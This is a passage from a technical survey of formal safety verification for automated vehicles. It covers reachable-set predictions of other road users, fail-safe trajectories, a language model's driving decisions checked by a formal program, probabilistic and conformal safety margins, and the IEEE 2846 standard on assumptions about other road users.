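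Legal safety uses the acceptable behaviours for Π_O, meaning the physically feasible ones that the traffic rules allow. The oncoming driver may brake as hard as possible or accelerate fully, but may not cross into the ego vehicle's lane, so the ego vehicle can pass. Some unlawful behaviour is so common that excluding it would be reckless. Koschi's default settings therefore let other vehicles exceed the speed limit by 20%.

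### From a moving car to an area of road

The computer starts with a map and a list of detected road users, each with a range of possible positions, speeds and directions wide enough to cover measurement errors. It then calculates each road user's reachable set under several simple models. One model limits only acceleration, and another limits only motion along the lanes. Each of these sets contains all lawful behaviour, so their intersection does too.

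The table shows how Koschi's default limits affect a car travelling at 30 m/s. The road is straight and has two lanes in the car's direction, each 3.5 m wide.

| Constraint | Default | Position of the car after 2 s |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration | at most 8 m/s² in any direction | 44 to 76 m ahead, up to 16 m to either side |
| Engine power | less forward acceleration as speed rises above 7 m/s | 44 to 63.6 m ahead |
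| Speed | at most 1.2 times the speed limit | no further change if the limit is 30 m/s |
| Lanes | only lanes in its own direction | within a strip 7 m wide |
| Reversing | forbidden | no further change yet |

Together these limits reduce the area from about 800 m² to less than 140 m². The near edge, which is the one that matters to a car behind, stays at 44 m because a driver may lawfully make an emergency stop. The ban on reversing matters only after 3.75 s, when the car can have stopped after travelling 56.25 m. Without the ban, the calculation would include the car moving back to 50 m by the fifth second.

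In the car-following example, legal safety therefore requires the same gap as RSS, 39.1 m, or 18.75 m without the response time. Like RSS, it leaves the automated vehicle more room in other situations by assuming that other drivers do not follow too closely or cut in without leaving enough room. Further constraints cover right of way at junctions and how tightly a vehicle can turn.

The computer next adds each road user's length and width to its possible positions to find the area of road that the road user may occupy. It calculates this area for whole intervals of time. If it checked only single moments a quarter of a second apart, a car travelling at 30 m/s would move 7.5 m unchecked between them.

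Some road users are hidden from the sensors. The program places imaginary ones, which Koschi calls phantoms, wherever a lane or pavement leaves the visible area, and predicts their movements in the same way as those of visible road users. At one simulated crossroads, with a sensor range of 33 m, it created three moving vehicles, two cyclists and 24 stationary obstacles. It leaves out any phantom that could not affect the ego vehicle.

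Cutting forbidden areas out of a reachable set leaves some positions that no lawful driver could be in. Kochdumper and Bak (2023), in *Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, give the example of a car approaching a no-passing sign at 30 m/s. Removing the far side of the line beyond the sign still allows the car to be over the line one metre before the sign, drifting further left. The car would reach the sign in a thirtieth of a second, too soon to get back. Their program tracks which control inputs lead to which positions and removes every input that would lead to a violation later. The simple cut is also safe, since it only makes the predicted area too large, but the more exact method leaves the ego vehicle more room.

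### A plan with a way out in memory

Over a long manoeuvre, the predicted areas would grow until they blocked the road. Pek, Koschi and Althoff, in *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, therefore check only a short stretch of the vehicle's plan, followed by a way out. Each planning cycle has five steps:

1. An ordinary planner proposes an intended trajectory, usually on the assumption that the others will do what is likely.
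2. The safety program keeps the first part of this trajectory and attaches a fail-safe trajectory, which takes the vehicle to a safe state by braking, swerving or both.
3. It compares the combined trajectory with all the areas that other road users could lawfully occupy.
4. If they never overlap, the vehicle drives the first part and keeps the fail-safe trajectory in memory.
5. If they do overlap, and no other combination passes the check, the vehicle follows the fail-safe trajectory it stored in an earlier cycle.

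Write O_ego(t) for the area that the ego vehicle may occupy at time t, including errors in steering and braking, and O_B(t) for the combined area of all the others. The check in step 3 is

O_ego(t) ∩ O_B(t) = ∅ for all t from 0 to t_h

where t_h is the end of the combined trajectory. The stored trajectory has already passed this check, so it remains safe however the others have behaved since, provided that they kept to the rules. As in the simplex architecture, nobody has to prove anything about the ordinary planner. If the computer fails, the vehicle can still follow the trajectory in memory.

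In the car-following example, suppose the gap is 44 m and each planning cycle lasts half a second. The planner proposes accelerating at 2 m/s². Doing this for half a second and then braking at 6 m/s² requires a gap of 39.1 m, so the program accepts the proposal. Half a second later, the ego vehicle is travelling at 31 m/s and the gap is 43.75 m, because the lead car has kept its speed. Accelerating again would require 44.8 m, so the program rejects it. Holding 31 m/s for half a second before braking requires only 39.3 m, so the program accepts that instead. If the planner had proposed only acceleration, the vehicle would have started braking.

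The program searches for the latest point at which the fail-safe trajectory can branch off, to disturb the intended trajectory as little as possible. It also selects gentle manoeuvres where possible, because the danger usually passes and the vehicle can return to normal driving. In a simulated motorway scene, the fail-safe trajectory led onto the hard shoulder in case a car in another lane suddenly cut in. Prediction took 11 milliseconds, planning 4 and the check 1.

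The fail-safe trajectory is a fixed path, so it cannot include reactions such as "wait, then take the free side". This makes the method more cautious than the pursuit game wherever such reactions matter. Frequent replanning removes some of this extra caution, because the vehicle can adjust its plan to what it has just seen. In car following, the fixed path adds no extra caution, because braking is the best response to anything the lead car can do.

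### Where a plan may end

A trajectory that is collision-free until t_h may still lead to a collision afterwards. If both cars in the car-following example start braking at the same moment, the lead car at 8 m/s² and the ego vehicle at 6 m/s², the gap shrinks by t² metres in t seconds. A check that covers only 3 s accepts any initial gap above 9 m. With a gap of 12 m, the cars are still 3 m apart when the check ends, and they collide half a second later.

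The Munich group therefore requires the plan to end in an invariably safe state, from which the vehicle can stay safe indefinitely. A car stopped in a suitable place is in such a state. So is a moving car that has a safe distance from the car in front and a proven method of keeping it, such as verified adaptive cruise control.

The second kind is useful when the vehicle cannot stop before the plan ends. After 3 s of braking, the ego vehicle is travelling at 12 m/s and needs another 12 m to stop, while the lead car is travelling at 6 m/s and needs 2.25 m. The gap must then be at least 9.75 m. Because the gap has already shrunk by 9 m, the initial gap must be at least 18.75 m, the same as in the pursuit game, although the program predicts only 3 s ahead.

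A stopped car might be blocking a junction, so stopping does not guarantee an invariably safe state. Designers must decide where the vehicle may stop and what they may expect of drivers approaching it.

### How quickly a pedestrian can set off

The size of the area predicted for a pedestrian depends heavily on the maximum acceleration the pedestrian is assumed to be capable of. Someone who starts from rest and accelerates at a constant rate *a* covers ½*at*² in *t* seconds, which is 1.2 m in 2 s at the limit of 0.6 m/s² that Pek and colleagues use. Koschi's later default is 1 m/s², and a test in a car park used 2 m/s². Koschi also limits walking speed to 2 m/s.

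The last column of the table assumes that the pedestrian stands 1 m from the path of a car that brakes at 6 m/s² without delay. It gives the highest speed at which the car can still stop before the pedestrian could step into its path.

| Acceleration limit | Distance covered in 2 s | Time to cover 1 m | Highest speed of the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 m/s² | 1.2 m | 1.8 s | 11 m/s (39 km/h) |
| 1 m/s² | 2 m | 1.4 s | 8.5 m/s (31 km/h) |
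| 2 m/s² | 3 m | 1 s | 6 m/s (22 km/h) |

If the designers assume a pedestrian accelerates at 0.6 m/s² and the pedestrian actually accelerates at 2 m/s², a car travelling at 11 m/s is still moving at 5 m/s when the pedestrian steps in front of it.

The evidence for the lowest limit comes from people who were walking, so it doesn't test the limit against a child who suddenly runs. Koschi and colleagues took the figure from a video of a street scene, then checked whether the recorded paths of 400 pedestrians stayed inside the predicted areas, and all of them did. For 11 of the 400, however, the measured speed was uncertain by up to 1.5 m/s. That alone can add 3 m to the prediction in 2 s, so these 11 paths are weak evidence about acceleration. The other 389 are better evidence because their speeds were uncertain by only 0.15 m/s.

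A higher acceleration limit does not always lead to a larger prediction. The program assumes that pedestrians stay off the road whenever they physically can, except at crossings where they have priority. Someone walking towards the kerb at 1.4 m/s needs 1.6 m to stop at 0.6 m/s², but only 0.5 m at 2 m/s². With the low limit, a person 1 m from the kerb cannot stop in time, so the program predicts a step into the road. With the high limit they can, so the program leaves the road out of the prediction. This is consistent with the proof that a larger Π_O can only shrink the safe action set, because the higher limit adds some movements to Π_O but also removes others by making the rule about staying off the road apply.

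### When someone breaks a rule

In every cycle, the program compares each road user's behaviour with the rules assumed for them. If someone breaks a rule, the program drops or relaxes that rule for that road user alone. A car that brakes at 10 m/s² gets a new limit of 10.5 m/s², and a car that crosses into an oncoming lane may use any lane from then on. The Munich method thus enlarges Π_O, which makes the ego vehicle more cautious around a road user who has already broken a rule. RSS does the opposite in its fifth rule, which reduces the offender's possible behaviours to a single prediction.

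The program relaxes the rules for pedestrians in stages. In one recording, a pedestrian walking at 1.4 m/s had just stepped into the road outside a crossing. The program first predicted that they would stop near the edge. Half a second and one step later, it dropped that assumption and predicted that they would walk straight to the other side within a corridor 2 m wide.

The ego vehicle may now depend on a fail-safe trajectory that the program checked before the offence. The check still holds for all other road users, because the trajectory avoids each road user's area separately. Whether it holds for the offender depends on where the offender goes. A car speeding two lanes away doesn't affect a plan to brake in the ego vehicle's own lane. But suppose an oncoming car crosses the centre line 100 m ahead, with both cars travelling at 30 m/s. The stored plan is to brake at 6 m/s², and it passed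 the check only because the program assumed the oncoming car would stay in its lane. If that car keeps coming, they collide after 1.8 s, with the ego vehicle still travelling at 19 m/s.

Pek and colleagues are therefore right that the stored plan remains safe when others depart from their most likely behaviour, but this does not cover unlawful behaviour. The program can repeat the check with the enlarged area, which takes about a millisecond, and search for a new way out, such as the hard shoulder. If it finds none, it can no longer guarantee safety with respect to the offender. For this case, Koschi proposes a reactive mode that reduces the severity of the crash. Legally, the ego vehicle has still not failed, because it did not cause the collision.

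The method works best when a road user's motion shows early that they cannot avoid breaking a rule. In a simulated scene, a pedestrian approached a red light at 1.35 m/s and was already too close to the road to stop. The program predicted that the pedestrian would step into the road and planned a swerve into the next lane. Half a second later, the pedestrian was on the crossing, and an ego vehicle travelling at 13.8 m/s could avoid a collision only by swerving, which another car in that lane could have prevented. At 12.5 m/s, braking would have been enough.

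### Tests from 2018 to 2020

In the car park test in November 2018, a BMW followed a fixed path at 2 m/s. Its planner ignored pedestrians, and the safety program attached a braking manoeuvre to each plan. When a pedestrian stood in the way, no new plan passed the check, so the car carried out its stored braking manoeuvre and stopped. It set off again after the pedestrian had walked away.

In March 2019 the group ran the prediction in another BMW on public roads, during four drives along a 17 km route between Unterschleißheim and Munich. In 29,818 planning cycles it predicted the movements of 163,715 detected road users and 211,863 phantoms, most of them presumably counted again in each new cycle. The predictions for each cycle took 10 milliseconds on average. The group calculated trajectories for the ego vehicle only afterwards, because it did not have permission to let the program drive.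 The tests therefore show that safe trajectories usually existed, but not how other drivers would have reacted to a car following those trajectories.

During the drives, the program also had to raise the acceleration limit for 0.03% of motor vehicles and 6.9% of pedestrians, and drop the lane rules for 31% of cyclists. Koschi attributes most of these cases to poor measurements and gaps in the map rather than to offences. One vehicle, for example, appeared to accelerate or brake at more than 14 m/s², which is hardly possible for a car on ordinary tyres.

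A gap in the map has the same effect as a traffic offence. If the map contains no lane for a cyclist, the prediction limits the cyclist's motion only by a maximum acceleration of 3.5 m/s², so within 3 s the cyclist could be almost 16 m to either side of the expected position. In one of the few scenes without a safe trajectory, such a cyclist was right beside the ego vehicle. The map also lacked the right of way for an oncoming car, so the program predicted that the car would turn across the ego vehicle's lane.

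*Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (Pek, Manzinger, Koschi and Althoff, *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2020; reprinted in Koschi) tested the complete method. The program first calculates the drivable area, which is everything the ego vehicle can still reach without entering any other road user's predicted area, and then looks for a smooth fail-safe trajectory within it. The test scenes came from real urban traffic and included junctions, pedestrians and lane changes, where accidents are common. The ego vehicle carried out only verified trajectories, even when the ordinary planner ignored all other road users. According to the article, the vehicle was not unreasonably cautious.

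### Checking a language model's driving decisions

The ordinary planner can also be a large language model. In *SANDRA*, first released in October 2025, Lin, Illing and Althoff give such a model a written description of the traffic and ask it to rank three decisions. Each decision pairs an action along the road (keep speed, accelerate, decelerate or stop) with a choice of lane. A program translates each pair into a logical formula. For example, "accelerate" requires acceleration to stay above 0.2 m/s² throughout. The program then calculates which states the ego vehicle can reach while satisfying the formula and avoiding the areas predicted for other road users. If no such state exists at some moment, the program rejects the decision and tries the next. If all three fail, or the model does not answer in time, the vehicle follows a fail-safe trajectory.

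In one scene, the ego vehicle was approaching traffic lights at 7.7 m/s, and the user had asked it to drive faster. OpenAI's GPT-4o, now an old model, ranked accelerating into the right-hand lane first. The program found no reachable states after 2.4 s because the car ahead would be in the way. The second choice, changing lanes at the same speed, also failed. The third, slowing down in the current lane, passed even when other road users could do anything the traffic rules permit.

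It failed when the ego vehicle also had to obey three traffic rules: keep a safe distance, do not brake sharply without reason, and respect the speed limit. The vehicle was already going too fast to satisfy the first two together, so it followed the fail-safe trajectory to a stop. Lin and colleagues use "legal safety" more broadly than Koschi does, requiring that the ego vehicle cause no traffic rule violation, whether or not a collision follows.

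They also used a motorway simulator to compare assumptions about other drivers. They did 30 runs in each of three settings and counted a run as successful if the ego vehicle completed it without a collision. DiLu is an earlier system in which a language model decides without a formal check. The SANDRA versions in this table did not enforce the three traffic rules.

| Setting | DiLu | SANDRA, others do what is likely | SANDRA, others may do anything lawful |
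|---|---|---|---|
| Four lanes, lighter traffic | 93.3% | 83.3% | 100% |
| Four lanes, denser traffic | 53.3% | 73.3% | 100% |
| Five lanes, denser traffic | 76.7% | 83.3% | 100% |

The last two columns differ only in the prediction, including how far ahead it looks, so comparing them directly shows the effect of the wider Π_O. In lighter traffic, the wider assumption reduced the average distance the ego vehicle covered in successful runs only slightly, from 114.4 m to 113.6 m. Enforcing the three traffic rules as well reduced this distance to 85.6 m and raised the share of fail-safe actions from 3.8% to 25.9%. Much of that increase arose because the ego vehicle began many runs too close to the car in front and had to brake first.

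Ninety runs without a collision are encouraging, but the true collision rate could still be as high as about 3%. The simulated drivers followed a standard model of sensible driving, so they were not set up to produce the worst case. The fail-safe action in the simulator was just harder braking, without the verified trajectory that the proof relies on.

The check can also miss an unsafe decision. The program overestimates what the other cars can do, which is cautious, but it also overestimates what the ego vehicle can do, because it treats the vehicle as a point that can accelerate in any direction within fixed limits. A decision that leaves no reachable states is certainly unsafe, but even when the program finds some, a real car may be unable to follow any path through them. A planner must therefore find an actual trajectory before the vehicle acts, and the fail-safe trajectory must be ready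 in case there is none.

GPT-4o took 5.6 s on average to answer, during which a car at 30 m/s travels 167 m. A much smaller model running on a local computer took 0.7 s, and the safety check took only 0.03 s. Checking all twelve possible decisions without a language model was also faster than waiting for the model's answer, so the language model is not needed to find a safe decision. It can help choose among the safe ones, for example when a passenger asks the car not to change lanes too often.

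## Other agents expected to do what is likely: a learning car at an intersection

The definitions so far treat every behaviour in Π_O alike, however rare it is. A planner can instead estimate how likely each behaviour is and accept a small probability of collision, δ. A probability distribution P over the other agents' policies then takes the place of Π_O, and "for every policy" becomes "with probability at least 1 − δ":

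A_safe(s; P, δ) = {a : there is an ego policy starting with a such that, with probability at least 1 − δ, no collision follows}

A larger δ can only add actions to this set. The real collision probability stays within δ if P is accurate, but it can be much higher if P is wrong.

In the car-following example, suppose that 2% of lead drivers are about to brake at 3 m/s², 0.1% are about to brake at 8 m/s² and the rest will hold their speed. These percentages are invented to show how strongly the gap depends on δ.

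| Accepted probability of collision | Hardest braking the gap allows for | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | 0.33 m |
| 1% | 3 m/s² | 1.7 m |
| 0.01% | 8 m/s² | 39.1 m |

Many planners make a single prediction for each car, often that it will keep its present speed. That prediction leads to the 0.33 m gap in the first row. If the lead driver then brakes at even 1 m/s², the cars touch within half a second, before the ego vehicle has begun to respond.

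### From trillions of futures to one per car

Isele and colleagues, at the Honda Research Institute, used predictions to protect a car learning to turn at a junction without signs. The car learned by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and receives rewards for good results. Ordinary trial and error includes crashes, so they wanted every policy the car tried during learning to be safe. They count a policy as safe if the probability of it ever leading the car into a danger state is less than δ. They acknowledge that this guarantee is weaker than others offer, because it assumes that drivers follow a known distribution and are not hostile.

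Finding the safe policies exactly would mean checking every sequence of joint actions. With |A| joint actions and T time steps there are |A|^T sequences, hence the 200 trillion for three agents. Isele and colleagues therefore assume that each agent chooses one high-level manoeuvre, such as turning left, and sticks to it for the whole period. Three agents with three manoeuvres each then have 27 combinations, or 270 joint positions to check over ten steps. If the planner considers only each agent's most likely manoeuvre, it has to predict 30 individual positions.

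These savings limit interaction, because an agent can no longer change its plan partway through, for example by giving up a turn when another car speeds up. The method allows for smaller corrections by surrounding each predicted path with a margin.

### Twenty thousand turns without a crash

At the junction, the car could wait or set off at 0.5, 1.0 or 1.5 m/s². For each acceleration, a program predicted the car's path through the junction and compared it with the paths all the other cars would take if they kept their speed. If the area around the car's predicted position overlapped the area around another car's at any step, the program masked that acceleration. The learning network could not choose a masked acceleration, but it could always choose to wait.

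Each predicted position had a margin of 2 m for detection errors, plus an amount that grew with the square of the prediction time. A quadratic curve is a natural choice because a car that accelerates steadily at a m/s² is ½at² metres ahead of a constant-speed prediction after t seconds. Isele and colleagues fitted the curve to recorded prediction errors and aimed to cover six standard deviations.

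They trained each network for one of two goals in a traffic simulator, with 20,000 runs per network. One goal was to disturb others as little as possible. The network earned 1 point for completing the turn and lost 0.1 points for every 0.2 s in which another vehicle was braking. The other goal was to keep far away from other cars. A turn whose closest approach to another car was d metres earned 0.1(d − 10) points, so the network gained 2 points at 30 m and lost half a point at 5 m. It also lost points for running out of time, since the car could otherwise have waited forever.

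There were no collisions during training. After about 7,000 runs, the distance-keeping network had largely stopped passing within 10 m of other cars, though it also ran out of time more often. In tests of 1,000 trials, it left much more room than the network trained to minimise braking, but the braking network made other cars brake less. The two goals favour different positions in a gap between two cars, because the middle gives the most distance and the front gives the driver behind the least reason to brake. A fixed rule with larger margins did much worse than the learned policies. The distance-keeping network often waited a little longer than it had to in light traffic, but tended to take the first opportunity in heavy traffic.

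Isele and colleagues then tried this network on a real car turning left at a T-junction in Mountain View, California. They give no figures for collisions, distances or braking for the real car.

The simulated drivers followed a standard car-following model and braked when the ego vehicle got in their way, which may partly explain why training was collision-free. A driver looking at a phone might not brake, and once the ego vehicle sets off, it keeps its chosen acceleration until it reaches its target speed.

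### What the guarantee assumes about the other driver

The probabilistic guarantee relies on Chebyshev's inequality. For any distribution, the probability of a result at least k standard deviations from the mean is at most 1/k². Isele and colleagues halve this bound because only errors towards the ego vehicle are dangerous.

In their example, another car's position differs from the prediction with a standard deviation of 5 m, which combines 4 m from the driver's deliberate control and 3 m from random noise (4² + 3² = 5²). The safety margin is three standard deviations, or 15 m. They assume that drivers want to avoid a crash, and that this driver moves 8 m away from the conflict. Noise would then have to carry the car 23 m toward the conflict to take it outside the margin. That is 7.7 times the noise's standard deviation, so the probability is at most 1/(2 × 7.7²), or about 0.9%.

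The result depends on the direction of those 8 m.

| Other driver's deliberate movement | Noise needed to leave the margin | Probability at most |
|---|---|---|
| 8 m away from the ego vehicle | 23 m | 0.9% |
| none | 15 m | 2% |
| 8 m towards the ego vehicle | 7 m | 9% |

The last row also covers a driver who has not noticed the ego vehicle and speeds up to get through the junction, because the effect is the same as if the driver were hostile.

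Halving the bound is also valid only if errors in both directions are equally likely. Without that assumption, the correct one-sided bound is 1/(1 + k²), which gives 1.7% for the first row and 16% for the last. The bounds for several cars add up, so five cars with a bound of 0.9% each have a total bound of more than 4%.

These are upper bounds, and the true probabilities may be far lower, but Chebyshev's inequality cannot show that they are low enough for traffic. Lowering the bound for a single car to one in a million would require a margin of about 2 km.

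### Calculating the chance of success for each action

*Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving* (Bouton, Karlsson and colleagues, 2019) replaces the fixed predictions with a model of how other road users behave from moment to moment. Two members of the Honda team were co-authors. The automated vehicle had to turn left at a junction without traffic lights, past a car, a pedestrian or both. It could brake at 2 or 4 m/s², hold its speed or accelerate at 2 m/s².

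A program first divides positions and speeds into a grid. It gives every goal state a success probability of 1 and every collision state a probability of 0. It then works backwards, calculating each action's chance of success by averaging over the states that might come next and assuming the best ego action in each of them. This resembles the repeated removal of unsafe states in the six-square game, with probabilities in place of a yes or no. The result P_max(s, a) is the highest probability of reaching the goal without a collision after taking action a in state s. The permitted actions are

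Act(s) = {a : P_max(s, a) > λ}

with λ = 0.9999, so δ is 0.01%. Because the calculation includes the ego vehicle's later reactions, it can permit creeping forward when there will still be time to brake. The Honda check, which follows fixed paths, cannot take that into account.

A probabilistic guarantee does not rule out unlikely moves by other agents, and such a move can leave the car in a state where no action passes the threshold. The car then takes the action with the highest chance of success. With a fixed Π_O, the car cannot end up in such a state as long as the other agents keep to Π_O.

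Bouton and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations of each policy. The table shows the results with both a car and a pedestrian present.

| Policy | Collisions | Average time steps to finish |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 3.62% | 42 |
| Reinforcement learning with a penalty for collisions | 0.96% | 22 |
| Random choice among permitted actions | 0% | 87 |
| Reinforcement learning among permitted actions | 0% | 28 |

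The permitted actions prevented collisions even under the random policy, before the car had learned anything. Ordinary reinforcement learning was faster, but raising its collision penalty did not make it equally safe. With a very high penalty, the car stayed where it was.

Bouton and colleagues point out that more simulations might still produce collisions. Zero collisions in 10,000 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.03%, three times what the threshold allows. The simulated driver and pedestrian also followed simple rules with small random variations, much like those in the model used for the calculation. The results therefore provide little evidence about safety around a driver who behaves differently, and Bouton and colleagues stress that the guarantee holds on real roads only if the model is conservative.

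Even if the model were perfect, 0.01% might not be low enough. A car that makes ten such turns a day makes 10,000 in less than three years, so the threshold allows an average of one collision in that time.

A model of one car and one pedestrian already has about 23 million states. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Scene Decomposition for Navigating Complex Urban Environments*, Bouton, Nakhaei and colleagues (2019) split busier junctions into small scenes like this one. They also simulated sensors that missed one in ten visible road users, and used five neural networks to estimate where hidden or undetected road users might be. The safety calculation still assumes that the car knows every road user's position and speed.

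### Counting on others to give way

Other drivers respond to what the ego vehicle does, and a planner can use this. *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) models a human driver as choosing the best response to the automated car's plan. A planner that treats the human as a moving obstacle merges behind them, whereas the paper's planner merges in front because it predicts that the human will brake. It also found less obvious moves, such as backing up slightly at a junction to get a human to go first. A user study in the paper suggested that such moves do influence people.

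The danger is that the human may not brake. Suppose the ego vehicle merges at 25 m/s, 5 m in front of a car doing 30 m/s. If its driver immediately brakes at 3 m/s², the gap shrinks by 4.2 m and the cars do not touch. If the driver keeps going, the car hits the ego vehicle after 1.4 s, even if the ego vehicle accelerates at 2 m/s². The merge is safe only if Π_O excludes drivers who fail to give way.

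Recorded traffic can make yielding look more reliable than it is. *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction*, by Tolstaya, Mahjourian and colleagues at Waymo, describes a model trained to predict what others will do given a particular path for the ego vehicle. Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka warn in *Interventional Behavior Prediction* (2022) that such models can be overconfident about the ego vehicle's influence, which makes them risky for planning.

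Suppose, for example, that half of all drivers are willing to let someone in. Human drivers try to judge this before merging, and merge in front of 90% of the willing drivers but only 10% of the unwilling ones. In the recordings, the other driver therefore gives way in 90% of merges. A model trained on them may predict that merging will make 90% of drivers yield. But if the ego vehicle merges without judging who is willing, only half will yield. To avoid this error, Tang and colleagues propose treating the ego vehicle's plan as an intervention, which means asking what would happen if the car took that path regardless of what had led human drivers to choose it.

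*Interactive Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles in Dense Traffic*, a 2019 paper on merging, estimates the ego vehicle's influence by comparing predictions with and without it. It attributes the whole difference to the ego vehicle, although the paper notes that a real driver may be braking for someone three cars ahead.

Learning a particular driver's preferences would help, but Liu and colleagues note that most encounters are too short to provide enough data, and that a wrong estimate can lead to dangerous manoeuvres. Their planner starts by assuming typical preferences and corrects its predictions when the driver acts differently than expected.

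A planner can also keep a second option open. *Contingencies from Observations* (2021) studies a left turn in front of an oncoming driver who may or may not yield. In its simulated scenario, a car that turns aggressively comes close to a collision if the driver does not yield, so the paper argues for plans that branch depending on what the driver does. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (Naumann, Lauer and Stiller, 2018) describes a planner that assumes others will cooperate and checks whether they do. A separate safety planner runs alongside it, similar in purpose to the Munich group's fail-safe plans.

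Two papers from 2026 take different approaches to a driver whose intentions are unclear. In *When to Probe and When to Act*, Wang, Chakravarty and Lyu (2026) have the car make small moves to find out how the driver reacts, and stop when it has little more to learn. Across 5,000 simulations, collision rates were 1.2% and 1.4% in the two reported sets of results, the lowest among the methods compared. When a safety check rejects a manoeuvre, *CARVE* (2026) looks for a small change by one of the road users that would make it acceptable while respecting right of way, without predicting the driver's response. In replays of real traffic, this recovered most of the manoeuvres that the check had wrongly rejected and that human drivers had resolved.

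### When a driver does something unexpected

A prediction can be wrong even if the other driver is not reacting to the ego vehicle. *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022) simulates a car that starts from rest and makes a U-turn at a junction while the ego vehicle approaches at 21 m/s. A neural network called Trajectron++ at first predicts that the car will stay still or move off slowly.

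When the ego vehicle relied fully on these predictions, it detected the conflict only 10.49 m before the stop line. Even at its maximum braking of 10 m/s², it needed 22 m to stop, so it ended up more than 11 m past the line. In a second version, the ego vehicle tracked how well the predictions matched the car's movements and relied on them less when the match was poor. It detected the conflict 52.46 m before the line and stopped at the line by braking at 4.2 m/s².

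Drivers may also change their behaviour partway through an encounter. *Decision Making for Autonomous Driving in Interactive Merge Scenarios via Learning-based Prediction* (2023) suggests that some people may become "combative" once they learn that automated cars always put safety first. In one test, a simulated driver turned aggressive after 3 s. The planner could adapt because it updated its estimate of the driver's behaviour before each new plan, but this helps only if the car still has room to respond.

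Safety limits learned from examples can also fail in unfamiliar situations. *Brain-SAD* (Rong, Yin and colleagues, 2026) argues that the limits used in reinforcement learning still depend on the training scenarios. A car may then choose nearly the same action whether a nearby vehicle is driving straight on or about to turn.

### Margins calibrated on past errors

Much recent work sets margins by conformal prediction, which needs no assumption about the shape of the error distribution. Engineers record a predictor's error in each of K runs and sort the errors by size. With 99 runs and δ = 10%, they take the 90th smallest error. If this is 3 m, the ego vehicle stays at least 3 m plus the usual safety distance away from every predicted position. In a new run, the error stays within 3 m with probability at least 90%.

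The smaller δ is, the more recorded runs the method needs, and the 0.01% that Bouton and colleagues used requires at least 9,999. The new run must also come from the same conditions as the recorded ones. The guarantee no longer applies if people drive differently, as they may in fog or in another city.

Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, adjust the margins to current conditions. Their program observes an indicator of how behaviour has changed, here how fast other agents are moving sideways. A generative model then produces prediction errors typical of those conditions, and the program enlarges the margin to allow for mistakes in the generated errors.

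The method was tested in a simulated two-lane corridor with two other agents, whose movements differed from the original data in ten ways. A fixed margin often led to collisions when the ego vehicle planned its path only once. Replanning at every step prevented many of these, even when the other agents moved outside their predicted regions. The enlarged margins kept the predictions at about the 90% target in all ten cases, with almost no collisions. The generative model had trained on five of the cases, and the other five lay between or close to them. The test therefore shows that the method can handle moderately unfamiliar behaviour, but it did not include behaviour unlike anything in the data.

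### When the ego vehicle changes the behaviour it predicts

A margin calibrated on past behaviour can become wrong as soon as the ego vehicle uses it. If the margin makes the car pass further from pedestrians, they may walk differently, and the recorded errors no longer apply. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, address this by changing the car's behaviour gradually. The car starts with a very large margin, and engineers record the prediction errors that result. The next margin is

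new margin = measured error + β × change in the ego vehicle's controls

where β limits how far a change in the car's controls can alter the other agents' paths. In a simulation with small drones, the first margin was 8 m and the measured error was 1.31 m. The rule reduced the margin only to 3.82 m in the first round, because a larger change might have altered the others' behaviour too much. After five rounds it was about 1 m.

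In a simulation with a car and a pedestrian, the target was again 90%, measured as the share of runs in which the pedestrian stayed inside the predicted region. With a single calibration, this share fell to almost zero. Repeated calibration without the β term did just as badly in the early rounds. Repeated calibration with the β term kept the share at the target throughout.

The near-zero figures are less serious than they look because the simulated pedestrian always moved away from the car. The predictor was deliberately designed to ignore this, so many of the errors were in the safe direction. In the drone simulation, ordinary calibration caused no collisions either, because the other drones had learned to avoid crashes. The guarantee also requires a known limit on how strongly others react. Like RSS, it therefore depends on an assumption about human behaviour, but about reactions instead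 of braking.

Binny and Dixit (2025) show in *Who Moved My Distribution?* that a single calibration can be either too cautious or not cautious enough. They simulated two vehicles avoiding each other, and then three. Only the ego vehicle allowed for prediction errors in the two-vehicle case, while all the vehicles did in the three-vehicle case. The accepted share of positions outside the predicted regions was 15% with two vehicles and 10% with three.

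| Method | Outside region, two vehicles | Collisions, two vehicles | Outside region, three vehicles | Collisions, three vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin for prediction errors | n/a | 43% | n/a | 35.2% |
| One calibration | 0.3% | 0% | 40.4% | 2.3% |
| Repeated calibration | 12.4% | 0.5% | 11% | 1% |
| Repeated calibration and retraining of the predictor | 4.1% | 1.5% | 7.1% | 0% |

With two vehicles, a single calibration made the ego vehicle so cautious that the vehicles sometimes blocked each other, and the ego vehicle reached its goal safely in only 90.5% of runs. Repeated calibration with retraining raised this to 97% but led to a few collisions. With three vehicles, the single calibration missed its target by a factor of four.

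Binny and Dixit prove that the margins eventually settle if each round of calibration changes behaviour less than the one before. With three vehicles and no retraining, the margins seemed to settle after four rounds but began to change again when calibration continued.

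## Who sets the assumptions: IEEE 2846 and UN Regulation 157

All these definitions need numerical values, such as how hard a lead car can brake, and so far the engineers behind each definition have mostly chosen their own. Standards bodies and regulators also influence the choice. The main standard lists the kinds of behaviour that developers must make assumptions about. Regulations can go further and specify which collisions a vehicle must be able to avoid before a manufacturer may sell it.

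### What counts as reasonably foreseeable

In April 2022, the engineering association IEEE published IEEE 2846-2022, its standard on assumptions about other road users (IEEE, 2022). It applies to any model of safe driving that relies on such assumptions, such as the safe-distance formula in RSS. In an overview of the draft, IEEE (2022) defines reasonably foreseeable behaviour as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence".

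Under this definition, Π_O can include unlawful behaviour. For example, enough drivers run red lights for the rate to be measurable, and IEEE's junction scenario mentions such drivers. The Munich group's legal safety mostly leaves them out until they have shown that they will break a rule. The definition is vague about rare behaviour because IEEE gives no threshold for the rate. Even something that happens once in a million encounters has a measurable rate if the recordings are long enough.

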